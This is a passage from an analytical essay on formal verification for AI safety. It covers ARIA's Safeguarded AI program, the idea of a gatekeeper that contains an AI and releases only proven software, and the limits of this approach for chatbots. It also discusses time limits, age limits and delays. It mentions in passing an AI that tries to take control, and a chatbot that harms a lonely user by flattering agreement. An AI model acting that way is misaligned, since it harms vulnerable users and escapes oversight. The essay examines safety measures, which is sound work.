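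Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, so they would represent a person as a set of possible behaviors and require the system to be safe for every one of them. This works for the robot because stopping is safe however the person moves. A chatbot may have no equivalent safe action. If the set includes people whom any reply might hurt, and whom silence might also hurt, nothing the chatbot does will pass the check. The designer could leave those people out of the set, but then the safety guarantee would not cover the people who most need protection.

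Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harm, and that a rule against "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model because the effects of advice depend on many facts. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

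(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million, but 37% if it is one in a thousand. The calculation needs a value for the error rate, *ε*, and nobody has one for a model of how a distressed person will respond to a message.

Another answer is that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This may be true of an AI that tries to take control, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that hurts a lonely user by agreeing with him, which takes no planning. The more convincing third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

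*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Its main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal errors, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. The essay cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. According to the essay, chatbots are even harder to model. A user might send a chatbot's reply to anyone, so the designer can't know whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context.

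A commenter on the essay objects that it mainly refutes the boldest claims and neglects narrower ones, such as the claim that a DNA synthesis machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is a fair point, since checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating the human body. It also suggests a way to deal with information that is dangerous in combination, by limiting the machine people would need to use it. Such a limit works whatever someone has learned from a chatbot, but only for dangers on the list, and only if people can't get an unrestricted machine elsewhere.

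### What the program has built by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI program. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

ARIA's plan for Safeguarded AI has changed considerably. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's leader, explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that there was little value in funding specialized ones. His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the program had moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. She also considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

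The program now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. HACMS, an earlier US military research program, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter.

In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they keep it in a containment vessel. In the program, the AI works inside a container and produces software along with a proof that the software meets certain criteria. Only the proven software leaves the container, and the program doesn't try to prove that the AI itself is safe. This is a promising envelope for a firewall, because engineers can specify what a firewall should do, but there is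 no such specification for a reply to someone in distress. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a critic of the approach, also supports using AI to produce verified software but rejects the idea that this can replace other work on AI safety.

Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proof work, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Faster proofs would therefore help most where people already agree on what harm is and can describe it. For example, a company could specify that no payment may take its pension fund below a certain balance, and a verifier could enforce that limit even against the most senior director, but the company could not specify in the same way that every payment must have an honest purpose.

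### Narrower products, time limits, age limits and delays

Designers can still reduce these harms, and sometimes eliminate one by giving up part of what a product does. A bank's help service that chooses from 200 approved replies can't invent an answer that encourages a delusion. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar design, in which a model may use only pre-approved inputs and outputs. They point out that checking every combination could take an unreasonable amount of work, and that the model would lose most of its usefulness.

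Developers need to do more than describe a product as narrow. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and they mostly used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. A developer who sells a chatbot as an office assistant should therefore expect lonely people to confide in it, which is known in machine safety as foreseeable misuse.

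Software can enforce a time limit exactly, but the studies don't show what the limit should be. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' study averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a 30-minute cap would have made little difference. OpenAI says ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025, but users can ignore them.

Limiting the length of a single conversation is easier to justify. ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, so a limit would keep conversations within the range where the monitor works best. A developer could find that range by testing, without deciding how much conversation is harmful. The software would need to carry any warning signs into the next conversation, and should not cut off someone who is in danger.

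Age limits are easier to justify than time limits, but harder to enforce. The robot standards avoid the problem by covering only workplaces with adult operators, whereas a child can open a chatbot at home and lie about their age. OpenAI announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, as Newsroom America reports. These measures may well protect many children, but they do nothing for vulnerable adults, and age is a poor guide to which adults are vulnerable. The participants in Fang and colleagues' study were 40 on average, and the older ones were somewhat more likely to become emotionally dependent.

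Delays are most useful against authorized misuse. If every first payment to a new supplier waits three days, and the software notifies someone other than the person who requested it, a colleague has time to discover who owns the supplier. The delay achieves nothing if the finance director requested the payment and is the only person notified. Delays are less useful for dangerous information, because nobody can take back an answer once the user has read it, so someone would have to review the request during the wait. In a conversation with a person in crisis, a delay could itself do harm.
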